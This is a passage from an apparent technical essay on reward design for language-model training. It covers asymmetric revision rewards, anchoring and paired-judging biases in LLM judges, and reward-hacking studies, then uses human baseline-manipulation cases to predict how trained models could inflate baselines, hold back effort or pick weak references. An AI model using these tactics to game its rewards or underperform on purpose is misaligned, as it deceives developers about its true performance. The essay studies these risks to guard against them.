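The edit is the better choice when the reference is 3 or 9, because both outcomes then lie on the same straight part of the reward. Using the draft's score as the reference puts the kink where it discourages editing most.

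The number of edits the reward covers also matters. Two independent edits of this kind, rewarded separately, earn −1.2 on average. If the reward instead depends on their combined effect, there is a 36% chance of gaining 6, a 48% chance of no change and a 16% chance of losing 6. The average reward is then 0.36 × 6 − 0.16 × 12 = +0.24, so making both edits is better than making neither.

KTO could teach the same caution if its labels came from comparisons with the draft. Suppose raters label an edited answer good if it beats the draft and bad if it doesn't. Suppose also that 60% of edits beat the draft, and the policy can't predict which ones will. At the start of training, each label pushes the policy in proportion to its weight. With equal weights, the net push towards editing is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. With double weight on bad answers, it is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Whether the asymmetry affects the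 policy's own choices therefore depends on what the labels mean.

### Rewarding corrections and penalising spoiled answers

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained models with an asymmetric reward for revising answers. A model answered a science question, received a comment that challenged its answer, supported it or asked for a check, and then answered again. The comment never revealed the correct answer. The reward depended on both attempts:

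| First answer | Second answer right | Second answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | +1.0 | −0.1 |

Compared with keeping the first answer, changing it from right to wrong lowers the reward by 1.6, and changing it from wrong to right raises the reward by 1.1. A loss therefore counts about 1.45 times as much as a gain. On a question with two options, a policy should switch only if there is at least a 59% chance that its first answer was wrong. With a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the threshold would be 50%.

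Xu and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, on chemistry, biology and earth science. Average accuracy after the comment rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for the model with 4 billion parameters and from 45.4% to 55.6% for the one with 9 billion. For the larger model, they added the parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
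|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.78% | 2.68% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.89% | 3.72% |
| Reward for the change between answers | 7.54% | 3.33% |
| With adjusted weights | 7.27% | 2.17% |
| With more weight on the second answer | 8.11% | 1.68% |
| With a second model choosing the final answer | 13.54% | 4.58% |

These are percentages of all questions. Adjusting the weights best fits the aim of the asymmetry, because it cut spoiled answers by about a third and hardly reduced corrections. But the tests were small, so the cut may amount to only about seven questions.

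The last step raised accuracy but removed the protection for right answers. The full system changed more right answers to wrong ones than the untrained model did, and the effect was stronger in the smaller model. In chemistry, the share of questions where this happened rose from 1.5% to 6.0%, while the share where a wrong answer was corrected rose from 1.0% to 16.5%. The full system is therefore better on average but less reliable for a user whose first answer was right.

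The reward itself may have encouraged some needless switching. Xu and colleagues compared rewards within a group of attempts at the same question, and those attempts could have different first answers. If two attempts correct a wrong answer and two keep a right one, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.6, averaging 0.8. Keeping a right answer then gets a negative advantage, even though its reward is positive. Comparing only attempts with the same first answer would avoid this.

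The penalty for staying wrong had to be small. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased corrections from 3.48% to 5.09%, but raising it to 0.4 sharply reduced corrections and increased spoiled answers. A larger penalty makes correcting an answer worth more relative to keeping one, which would explain more switching but not the fall in corrections.

### When the extra weight is worth having

An asymmetric reward makes sense when a loss does more harm than an equal gain does good. A change that breaks working software can stop a business from operating, while an equally large improvement may only save its users a few seconds. If a one-point loss matters twice as much as a one-point gain, doubling losses makes the reward accurate. But if the judge's ratings already reflect the extra harm, doubling losses counts it twice.

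If gains and losses matter equally, the extra weight gives up useful improvements. Suppose each draft has one possible edit worth plus or minus 3 points, the chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the policy knows that chance. The best policies would then differ as follows:

| | Drafts improved | Drafts made worse | Average gain per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.75 |
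| Losses doubled | 27.8% | 5.6% | 0.67 |

Doubling the weight on losses cuts the number of spoiled drafts by more than half and reduces the average improvement by 11%. Many developers might accept that trade. The reduction is larger for a policy that can't tell good edits from bad ones. If every edit has a 60% chance of success, as in the earlier example, the policy loses the whole average gain of 0.6.

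A noisy judge also makes the policy too cautious. Suppose an edit doesn't change the text's quality, but the judge's score for it is equally likely to be 1 point too high or 1 point too low. With losses doubled, the edit earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, while returning the identical text earns 0. Even an edit that improves the text must improve it by more than a third of a point to earn more on average than no edit. Averaging several judgements would reduce this bias.

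The problem can grow when the reward covers each step of a longer task. Without discounting, counting losses λ times gives

total reward = final score − initial score − (λ − 1) × total of the drops

Doubling losses has the opposite effect to counting only gains, which let the agent earn more by going backwards first. If a document's score goes from 5 to 2 to 7, the agent earns −1, whereas it earns 0 if the score stays at 5. A programmer often has to break a program temporarily to reorganise it, and a model trained this way would learn to leave the old structure alone. Applying the extra weight only to the final result would still penalise a program that ends up worse, without penalising the steps in between.

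## How showing a judge the reference changes its scores

A developer can test whether a new summary beats a reference by having the judge score each one alone and subtracting the scores, or by showing the judge both and asking which is better. With separate scoring, the reference affects the reward only through its own score. When the judge sees both, the reference can also change its assessment of the new summary.

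The form of a reward doesn't show whether the judge compared each answer with the reference or scored it separately. Fu and colleagues' sigmoid reward estimates a win rate, but their reward model scored every answer separately. Beam's judge compared each answer with the anchor answer.

### A pull towards the reference or a push away from it

Anchoring pulls a judgement towards the reference. Contrast pushes it away, as when lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in ice. If r is the score the judge would give an output alone, a simple model of both effects is

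score beside the reference = r + k(r_ref − r)

where k is positive for anchoring and negative for contrast. Suppose a summary would score 7 alone and the reference scores 4. With k = 0.2 the summary gets 6.4, and with k = −0.2 it gets 7.6.

If k is the same for every output and the reference is fixed, neither effect does much harm. The lead over the reference becomes (1 − k)(r − r_ref), so every lead shrinks or grows by the same factor, and better summaries still score higher. Problems arise when k varies between outputs or when the policy can change the reference. Suppose the reward is just the final summary's score, but the judge also sees the policy's draft. If the draft gets worse, from 6 to 4, the score of a final summary worth 7 drops from 6.8 to 6.4 under anchoring and rises from 7.2 to 7.6 under contrast. Contrast can therefore reward a worse draft even when the reward doesn't subtract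 the draft's score.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic evidence for anchoring in people, Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment with a wheel of fortune. People saw the wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one.

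*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) found a similar effect on prices. Students considered the last two digits of their social security number as a price before bidding on several products. Those with numbers in the top fifth bid an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated another experiment from that paper, on how much people wanted to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a much weaker effect. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021), a meta-analysis of anchoring in prices, found a moderate average effect, with a correlation of roughly 0.3.

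The numbers in these experiments carried no information, whereas a reference answer often contains useful information about what a good answer looks like. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that even seeing previous scores can improve raters' calibration when individual human ratings are noisy.

### Earlier scores and language-model judges

Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight language models judge 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the marking guide. In another, the prompt also described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a "prior score". The prior score was random and always below 4, so it gave no information about the text.

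Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw this information. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, with a drop of only 0.01. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Averaged over the judges, the drop was about 0.3 points in summarisation, creative writing and factual questions, but only 0.05 in code review.

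The direction of the shift fits anchoring better than contrast. These were decent texts, so if contrast dominated, a failing score beside them should have made them look better. But the simple formula above doesn't fit well. In closer tests on a few judges, adding the information shifted the scores markedly, while changing the prior score within the failing range made little further difference. The judges may have reacted mainly to being told that the text had failed before. The experiment didn't test high prior scores, and it can't isolate the prior score's effect because the attempt number appeared with it.

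Asking the judge to reason step by step did not reduce the effect on scores, and neither did warning it to disregard the information. A developer who tells the judge which score the new output has to beat takes a similar risk.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the score attached to a reference answer substantially affected the distribution of judges' scores, which it calls reference answer score bias. The order of the marking guide and the labels for the scores mattered less.

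### Paired judging magnifies small differences

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, compared separate scoring with paired judging. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, and recorded which answer each judge preferred. They then had a language model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, and told it to leave the facts unchanged, including any errors. The rewrite reversed about 35% of the paired verdicts but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores.

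Since MT-Bench has no objectively correct preferences, some of those reversals might have been reasonable. In a second test, each task came with three formatting rules that a program could check, and the judges had to assess only whether an answer followed them. When an answer that broke one or two rules also sounded assertive, judges comparing two answers became much worse at preferring the one that followed all three. Judges scoring each answer separately stayed about as accurate as before.

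Paired judges also rarely rated two answers as equally good. When two answers followed the rules equally well, judges scoring them separately gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge. Paired judges could declare a tie, but did so in only 2% to 7% of cases.

A judge can have the same bias under both methods and still produce these results. Suppose its impression of an answer is the answer's quality plus 0.2 for a confident tone. Two answers of quality 6, one of them confident, then leave impressions of 6 and 6.2. If the judge rates them separately in whole numbers, both get a 6, but if it has to choose between them, it picks the confident one every time, and the policy gets a reward of 1 with the tone and 0 without it. Separate scoring therefore offers less protection when the scores are fine-grained, because the 0.2 remains in the score and GRPO's division by the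 group's spread can turn it into a large advantage.

Tripathi and colleagues also found that a judgement can change with the surrounding answers. When Llama 3 models ranked three answers and one was replaced, the order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases. Random inconsistency probably explains some of these reversals. The main tests used four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, which gave verdicts without reasoning first. Stronger judges that reason may be less affected.

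In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how much random inconsistency to expect from a judge. Two small OpenAI models compared each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times and scored each answer alone 50 times. The average gap between the separate scores was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a 10-point scale. On average, 13.6% of paired verdicts disagreed with the judge's own majority verdict, and on about a quarter of the questions more than 20% did. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, also favoured the answer shown first on 21 of the 29 questions.

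Yagubyan reads this as evidence that forced choices exaggerate weak or nonexistent differences. That is plausible for the unstable verdicts. But on roughly a third of the questions, each judge picked the same winner all 50 times, so those verdicts reflected some stable difference. It could be a real improvement that a 10-point scale is too coarse to show, or a tone that the judge always picks.

Comparisons may have an advantage. Language models that rate academic papers separately tend to bunch their scores, and some earlier work found that comparing papers was better at picking out the more highly cited ones. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) checked such judgements against human scores and found that the advantage came from where the scores fell on the scale, not from a better ordering of the papers. Recalibrating the scores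 removed the advantage. If that holds more widely, the advantage may matter little in training, because an algorithm that subtracts the group average already ignores an overall shift in the scores.

### Three training results that seem to disagree

*Pref-GRPO* reported that rewarding win rates instead of scores reduced reward hacking in image generation. In *Echo-N1*, a comparison with reference answers delayed reward hacking. In a study of debate training, paired judging sped it up. The three experiments changed different things, and only some showed the judge two outputs.

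*Pref-GRPO* compared three rewards on two tests of how well images match their prompts:

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| Score of each image | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rate calculated from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rate from a model that compares images | 69.46 | 70.53 |

The third row is the version mentioned earlier that reduced the drift towards dark images. Its reward model scored each image alone, so the improvement isn't evidence about paired judging. The larger gain in the last row came with a different reward model, one trained to reason about pairs, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the comparison itself.

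*Pref-GRPO* argues that win rates help because GRPO turns tiny gaps between scores into large advantages, and win rates avoid this. The arithmetic doesn't support that explanation when win rates are calculated from scores. Suppose four images score 6.00, 6.01, 6.02 and 6.03. Their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and GRPO gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as it gives the raw scores. Win rates do make a difference when one image has an extreme score. With scores of 6.0, 6.1, 6.2 and 9.0, the best image has an advantage of +1.73 on raw scores and +1.34 on win rates. The improvement therefore more likely comes from limiting outliers, much as the caps discussed earlier do.

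In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model for empathetic conversation. They compared two runs that used the same reward model, WorldPM. In the first, the reward was WorldPM's raw score for each reply. In the second, it was the probability WorldPM gave that the reply was better than a fixed reference reply. Replies suddenly became much longer and the reward rose sharply after about 3,000 training samples with raw scores, and after about 4,000 with the reference.

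That comparison added a reference but also capped the reward, because a probability can't exceed 1. WorldPM also scores replies individually, so the probability presumably came from two separate scores. If so, this is another test of a capped reward, not of paired judging. Zhang and colleagues found that rounding the probability to a win or a loss delayed the hacking further, which also suggests that the delay came from the form of the reward.

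They avoided the sudden growth in length by switching to their own reward model, which reads a reply and a reference together and reasons before choosing. This comes closer to testing paired judging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pairing because the reward model changed too. WorldPM, the earlier model, favoured long replies, partly because the better replies in its training data were usually longer. Yet it scored 98.0% on a preference test, while the new model scored 93.3% under a stricter rule that required the right choice in both orders. Accuracy on stored pairs evidently didn't predict which reward model a policy would exploit.

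Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) come closest to isolating the effect of showing the judge two outputs, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read one solution and voted on whether its final answer was correct. In the paired version, the judge read two solutions to the same problem from the model being trained and picked the better one. The chosen solution received a reward of 1 and the other received 0.

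Kenton and colleagues hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge less likely to believe a wrong one. Instead, the policy learned to exploit the paired judge faster than the baseline, because the judge based its choices on things other than correctness.

Forcing the judge to pick a winner may explain much of this. If the policy solves 70% of problems, at least 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs will contain two correct answers or two wrong ones. Correctness can't decide those comparisons, so something else must determine the reward. Allowing ties might help, but Tripathi and colleagues' judges hardly ever declared one.

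The paired test was preliminary. It used all the problems for training, leaving none for validation, and nobody analysed the resulting solutions in detail. Kenton and colleagues compared it with a baseline that used the same data and the same total number of judgements, so these limitations don't obviously favour either version. The policy supplied both solutions, and a fixed set of good reference solutions might have worked differently.

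Their main experiment shows that extra text can help a judge. A second copy of the policy wrote a short critique of each solution and was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution. With these critiques, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the policy's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline. But when the critiques had no word limit, they grew long and persuaded the judge to reject the solution almost every time. More text gives a judge more information, but it also gives the policy more ways to influence the judge.

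Across the three studies, the favourable results obtained with the same reward model probably came from limiting extreme rewards, which doesn't require a judge to see two outputs. The one experiment that introduced paired judging without a new judge found more reward hacking. That result is preliminary and comes from mathematics, where a judge can assess a solution without a comparison, so it may not carry over to images or conversation, where an absolute score means less.

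### Learning from pairs but scoring alone

A developer can also use comparisons to train the judge and then have it score every output alone. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this for judges of generated images. For each pair in which one image was known to be better, the judge scored each image several times without seeing the other.

Bai and colleagues first rewarded the judge according to the Bradley–Terry probability that the better image's score would win. A wider gap always brought a higher reward, so the judge learned to exaggerate, and its scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale. The researchers then switched to a threshold, giving a score for the better image a reward of 1 if it exceeded the worse image's average score by a set margin. The same rule applied in reverse to the worse image. If the worse image averages 6 and the margin is 0.5, a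 score of 6.8 for the better image gets the same reward as a 9. The judge therefore learns to tell the images apart without being rewarded for exaggerating the difference.

### Precautions for paired judging

The easiest precaution is to judge every pair in both orders. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends declaring a tie, or asking a person, if the preference changes with the order. Repeated votes reduce the remaining noise. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 votes matched the verdict from all 50 trials 95% of the time on average. Neither step removes a preference for a confident tone, because the confident answer wins in both orders and on every vote.

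Varying the reference can expose anchoring and contrast. The developer asks the judge to score the same output alone, beside a weak reference and beside a strong one. If a summary gets 7 alone, the patterns might look like this:

| | Beside a reference worth 4 | Beside a reference worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Anchoring | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Contrast | 7.6 | 6.6 |

Changing a reference's tone while keeping its content the same is a similar test for distraction. Any earlier scores and attempt numbers should be left out of the prompt, since telling the judge to ignore them may not work.

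Throughout training, the developer should also have the judge score a sample of outputs without the reference. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a rise in the win rate from 50% to 80% corresponds to an improvement of 1.4 points. If the scores given without the reference rise by only 0.2, that corresponds to a win rate of about 55%. The policy may have really improved in a way those scores are too coarse to register, or it may have found a style that wins comparisons. People who read the outputs without seeing the reference can help determine which happened.

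## How people move the baselines they are paid to beat

An accurate judge is not enough when the agent can move the reference. Economists and regulators have documented people and firms doing this when they are paid to beat a baseline. Some inflate the baseline before anyone measures it. Others hold back so that their next target stays low, or pick a flattering comparison. These tactics need different amounts of foresight, which affects how likely a trained model is to learn each one.

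### Inflating the baseline

In 2007, a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, joined a programme that paid large electricity users to cut their consumption. New England's grid operator measured each cut against a baseline, the customer's average use of grid electricity over its first five business days in the programme. The mill needed about 95 megawatts and usually generated nearly all of it on site. *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), a settlement with the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, describes how the mill turned its generator down by 30 to 40 megawatts for those five days and bought replacement electricity from the grid, at an extra cost of about $120,000. The mill then returned its generator to normal output and collected payments for the apparent reduction.

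Electricity customers paid more than $3.3 million over six months for cuts in power use that never happened. The mill received about $2.8 million of that, 24 times what it had spent to inflate the baseline.

FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) explains why the operator's daily updates didn't correct the baseline as they should have. The updates skipped any day on which the operator had accepted a customer's offer to cut consumption. This rule was presumably meant to protect honest customers, whose real cuts would otherwise have lowered their own baselines. The mill offered to cut consumption almost every weekday at the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour, and the operator nearly always accepted, so the baseline hardly moved.

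The mill agreed to these facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. The Sun Journal reported that the consultants who proposed the plan denied wrongdoing and said the programme had a design flaw. FERC also imposed a $5 million penalty on a second paper mill, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013). That mill and the consultants asked a federal court to dismiss the cases, as Judge Woodlock described in *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Silkman*. Under the programme's rules, the first mill earned money by making its baseline worse, whether or not this was fraud.

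Carbon credits created a similar incentive on a larger scale. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The baseline was the amount of HFC-23 a plant would otherwise have released, which depended on how much HCFC-22 it made. Each tonne of HFC-23 destroyed counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide and could earn 11,700 credits.

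If a plant that makes 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant lets its HFC-23 waste rate rise from 2% to 3%, it has 10 more tonnes of the gas to destroy, which earns it 117,000 credits. At €10 each, a little below the mid-2011 price, the credits are worth €1.17 million. Destroying the gas costs less than €1 per credit, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

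*Has JI Reduced GHG Emissions?* (2015), by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, examined four Russian plants in Joint Implementation, the Kyoto scheme for industrialised countries. The plants made HCFC-22 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), another greenhouse gas. In June 2011, two Russian projects dropped the safeguards that had limited the incentive to produce more waste. The paper found that waste production jumped at about that time, mostly because the plants produced more waste per tonne of product. At all four plants, waste rose just when producing more of it began to earn more credits. Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the plants received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of all the credits issued to them for periods without safeguards.

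One plant's waste SF₆ rose from 2% of its useful output to 16.9% after it could earn credits, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Some of the extra waste may have been reported but never produced, since two of the projects sometimes reported destroying more HFC-23 than they had produced. Yeo (2015) notes in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that host countries issued 97% of the scheme's credits without international oversight.

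A cap on the creditable waste rate did not solve the problem either. The Clean Development Mechanism, Kyoto's scheme for developing countries, usually capped the rate at the lower of 3% and the plant's lowest rate in recent years. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) found that most plants ran exactly at their caps or just above them. The two plants that had periods when they could not earn credits both produced much less waste per tonne of refrigerant in those periods, and one plant's rate fell to 1.1%. The sample is small, but comparing each plant with itself rules out differences in equipment between plants as the explanation.

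Carbon Pulse reported a more favourable study of the same scheme. Some plants had increased refrigerant production during the years that set their baselines and later received too many credits, while others received too few. The errors may have cancelled out overall, but each plant would still have had a reason to inflate its own baseline.

### Holding back to keep the next target low

*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses what happens when current performance helps to set future targets. Doing well now brings a reward but also a harder target. People may respond by holding back, which economists call the ratchet effect.

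Suppose a worker earns $1 for every unit above a target and loses $1 for every unit below it. The target is 100 units in the first period, and in the second period it equals the first period's output. The worker can produce 100 units easily, or 120 with extra effort that feels as bad as losing $8.

| Output in the two periods | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120, then 120 | 20 − 8 = 12 | 0 − 8 = −8 | 4 |
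| 100, then 120 | 0 | 20 − 8 = 12 | 12 |

Holding back in the first period triples the worker's total, and the employer loses 20 units. With a fixed target of 100, the worker would produce 120 in both periods and gain 24.

The effect is usually weaker if targets adjust gradually. Suppose each new target moves a share a of the way from the old target to the latest result. One extra unit today raises the next target by a, the one after that by a(1 − a), and so on. If γ is the discount factor, the share of today's reward that is left after all these later losses is

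(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − a))

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, only 18% of the incentive remains if targets move halfway to each result, and 53% remains if they move a tenth of the way. As γ approaches 1, the incentive disappears even with slow adjustment, because higher targets eventually cancel the whole gain. If γ is 0, the agent ignores the future and the full incentive remains.

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, tested this with students who played workers and firms. Each worker rented a food stand from a firm for two stages. The firm saw the worker's output in the first stage, but not how talented the worker was, and then set the fee for the second. A talented worker earned more in the first stage by producing a lot, but could expect to pay for it later:

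| Output in first stage | First stage | Likely fee in second stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 35 | High | 34 | 69 |
| Low | 22.5 | Low | 70 | 92.5 |

Talented workers chose low output 61% of the time in the first stage, compared with 4% in practice rounds that had only one stage. Their caution was justified, because firms charged the high fee 92.5% of the time after high output and 11.9% after low output. Competition nearly eliminated the effect. When two firms competed for each worker, talented workers always chose high output, since they could leave a firm that raised its fee. When two workers competed for each firm, talented workers chose high output 88% of the time, since they had less reason to protect the future terms of a job they might lose anyway.

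Schools provide evidence from outside the laboratory. From 1996, North Carolina paid bonuses to staff at schools that met targets for growth in test scores. The targets depended on pupils' earlier scores, so better results in fifth grade meant a harder target in sixth grade. A school that continued to eighth grade had to meet that target itself, whereas if a school ended at fifth grade, the target fell to the pupils' next school. Macartney (2016) compared such schools and found that they held scores down less when they had fewer years left with their pupils. They did this mainly through teachers' effort and, to a lesser extent, by changing which teachers taught which classes.

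Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, studied the sales staff of a Chilean drinks company. The company's central sales division calculated each monthly goal from a published formula:

goal = 0.25 × last month's sales + 0.15 × sales two months ago + 0.10 × sales three months ago + 0.50 × sales a year ago

Selling 100 extra cases in one month thus raises later goals by 25, 15, 10 and 50 cases, or 100 in total. If pay were proportional to sales minus the goal, a salesperson who did not discount the future would gain nothing from the extra sales. The company instead paid commission as an S-shaped function of the ratio of sales to goal.

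In 2016, the company extended this formula to staff whose supervisors had set goals as they liked. Some supervisors had raised goals sharply after good months and others hardly at all, so the change weakened the ratchet for some staff and strengthened it for others. Bojilov and colleagues estimated that reducing a supervisor's ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19%. The first step up from no ratcheting hurt sales the most, about twice as much as going from an average level to a high one.

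Sales also slowed during the month as staff neared their goals. Once staff had passed 120% of the goal, daily sales were 27% below the usual level. Bojilov and colleagues interpret this as staff holding back out of concern about future goals, but the company also stopped increasing commission at 125% of the goal, which could explain part of the slowdown.

Some field evidence is less direct. *The Ratchet Effect* (2022) uses a model to show that tests in earlier studies can detect a ratchet effect where none exists. Evidence from experiments and rule changes therefore deserves more weight than simple correlations between past results and later effort.

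### Choosing a flattering comparison

Sometimes an agent can choose a different baseline without changing its behaviour. Suppose a fund that invests in small companies returns 10% in a year when small-company shares return 12% and large-company shares return 8%. The fund trails a small-company index by 2 percentage points but beats a large-company index by 2.

*Performance Evaluation and Self-Designated Benchmark Indexes in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Sensoy, 2009) found that almost a third of actively managed, diversified US share funds named an index that didn't match their investment style. Investors still put more money into funds that beat their named index, even after Sensoy accounted for better measures of performance. A fund's style can drift after it names an index, so a mismatch alone does not prove manipulation.

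Mullally and Rossi found in *Moving the Goalposts?* that US funds tended to add indexes with low past returns and drop those with high past returns, which made the funds' records look better. Funds with high fees or poor recent results were more likely to do this. They attracted extra money afterwards but continued to do worse than similar funds. A fund needs no forecast to make such a change, because it already knows which index it would have beaten.

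Company boards face a related choice when they pick which firms to compare with their own in setting a chief executive's pay. If three peers pay $6 million, $8 million and $10 million, the median is $8 million. Replacing the lowest-paying firm with one that pays $12 million raises the median to $10 million.

Faulkender and Yang (2010), in *Inside the Black Box*, found that firms appeared to favour highly paid peers, even after allowing for industry, size and the movement of executives between firms. The pattern was stronger where the chief executive also chaired the board. One reply is that firms choose the peers they compete with for executives, which for a talented executive include better-paying firms. Albuquerque, De Franco and Verdi (2013), in *Peer Choice in CEO Compensation*, concluded that the link between highly paid peers and pay mostly reflected talent. Talent is hard to measure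 separately from pay, so this dispute is harder to settle than the one over funds. In both cases, though, the party being evaluated, or a board close to it, helps to choose the comparison.

### Remedies and their costs

An agent cannot move an outside baseline, but that baseline may fit the agent's case badly. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 set school targets that did not depend on pupils' past scores. Schools could not lower them by holding back, but a school with well-prepared pupils could meet them with little effort. For HFC-23, Carbon Market Watch proposed capping the waste eligible for credits at 1% of refrigerant production or less. A plant with a natural waste rate of 3% would then earn credits for at most a third of the gas it destroyed. Many plants would probably have taken part anyway because the credits were so valuable, but where profits are smaller, a strict baseline can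 drive honest participants away.

An employer can also promise not to raise targets after good results, but workers have to believe the promise. Laffont and Tirole (1988) point out that contingencies are often hard to foresee, so contracts leave some people with discretion, which they can exercise using whatever the other side has revealed. Bojilov and colleagues estimated that ending ratcheting completely would raise the Chilean company's sales by 34% to 39%. They called this an upper bound because no company could credibly commit never to use past sales. A developer can commit more easily by storing the reference outputs before training starts, although the model may improve until those outputs are too easy to beat.

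Relative performance evaluation replaces the target with other people's results. If a heatwave raises every salesperson's drink sales by 30 cases, subtracting colleagues' average sales from each person's total removes those 30 cases. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) showed that such comparisons are useful only when agents' results share some uncertainty, and that competition has no value in itself. Subtracting the average result of n colleagues removes the variance from shared luck but adds 1/n of the variance from one person's individual luck. With few colleagues and little shared luck, the comparison makes the measure noisier.

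The colleagues' average also works as a baseline that one person's effort can't change, much like the other agents' actions in Wolpert and Tumer's difference reward. This baseline fails if people can affect each other's results. A salesperson who makes every colleague sell 5 fewer cases gains as much as one who sells 5 more. A whole group can also agree to work less, because if everyone sells 20 fewer cases, all the differences stay the same.

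Laboratory evidence on the ratchet effect suggests that communication matters for agreements to hold back output. Cardella and Depew (2018) found that workers held back when the experimenters measured each person's output. When they measured only the group's output, workers did not hold back unless they could talk to each other.

### What each manipulation requires

Holding back means giving up a reward now for an easier target later, and many people fail to notice that option. In *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023) randomly assigned 1,294 new warehouse workers to targets that either depended on their own past speed (a ratchet) or did not. A model of fully rational workers predicted that the ratchet would reduce effort by at least 5.5%. The actual reduction was a statistically insignificant 0.1%. The workers did care about money,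 since introducing bonuses with fixed targets had raised effort by 12.5%. In a second experiment lasting 10 months, the ratchet reduced effort by only 1.0%.

Abeler and colleagues then gave warehouse workers an online task under either the same kind of scheme or a simpler one. Only 19% of those under the original scheme mentioned the effect on future targets when they described the best strategy, compared with 44% under the simpler one. The Chilean sales staff responded far more strongly, perhaps because they had years of experience and discussed a goal every morning. Even the students in Charness and colleagues' experiment, who had a simple payoff table, needed some practice, and most of those who learned to hide their talent first revealed it in a few early rounds.

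Training can teach a model to lower its baseline even if the model can't predict the reward and doesn't know how it is calculated. In the earlier example of a reward for improving on a draft, the draft scores might vary by chance between 4 and 6 while the final summaries all score 7. Attempts with poorer drafts then get larger rewards, so training makes poorer drafts more likely.

Suppose the model receives a separate reward for each task, and its score on one task becomes the reference score for the next. Holding back lowers the current reward and raises the next one, but the next one comes in a later episode, and an ordinary algorithm does not credit it to the earlier output. This corresponds to γ = 0 in the ratchet formula, so the model keeps its full incentive to do well.

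| Manipulation | What the agent must be able to do | When trial and error is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Inflating the baseline | Affect the measurement that sets it | When the same reward covers the measurement and the later result |
| Holding back | Accept less now for an easier target later | When one reward covers several successive targets |
| Choosing a comparison | Select or replace the reference | When the same reward covers the choice |

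Whether a learning algorithm can find a manipulation depends on how much behaviour each reward covers, not on how long the manipulation takes. The Rumford plan needed a consultant who could foresee the six months of payments that would follow a $120,000 expense. A learning algorithm could find the same plan by accident if it received the total profit for those six months as a single reward and could repeat the period many times.

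Models rewarded for improving on their own work within an episode should therefore learn to inflate the baseline before they learn to hold back. This prediction is based on how training assigns credit, not on how often people do either. Models that can choose their own baseline may learn to pick a weak one just as early. Holding back becomes easier to learn when a long task has several milestones, each with a target based on performance at the previous one, and one reward covers them all. A model could also hold back across separate episodes if it knew how developers set its targets and cared about its later rewards, but it would need the foresight that most of the warehouse workers lacked.

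## How models worsen or bypass the baseline they are rewarded for beating

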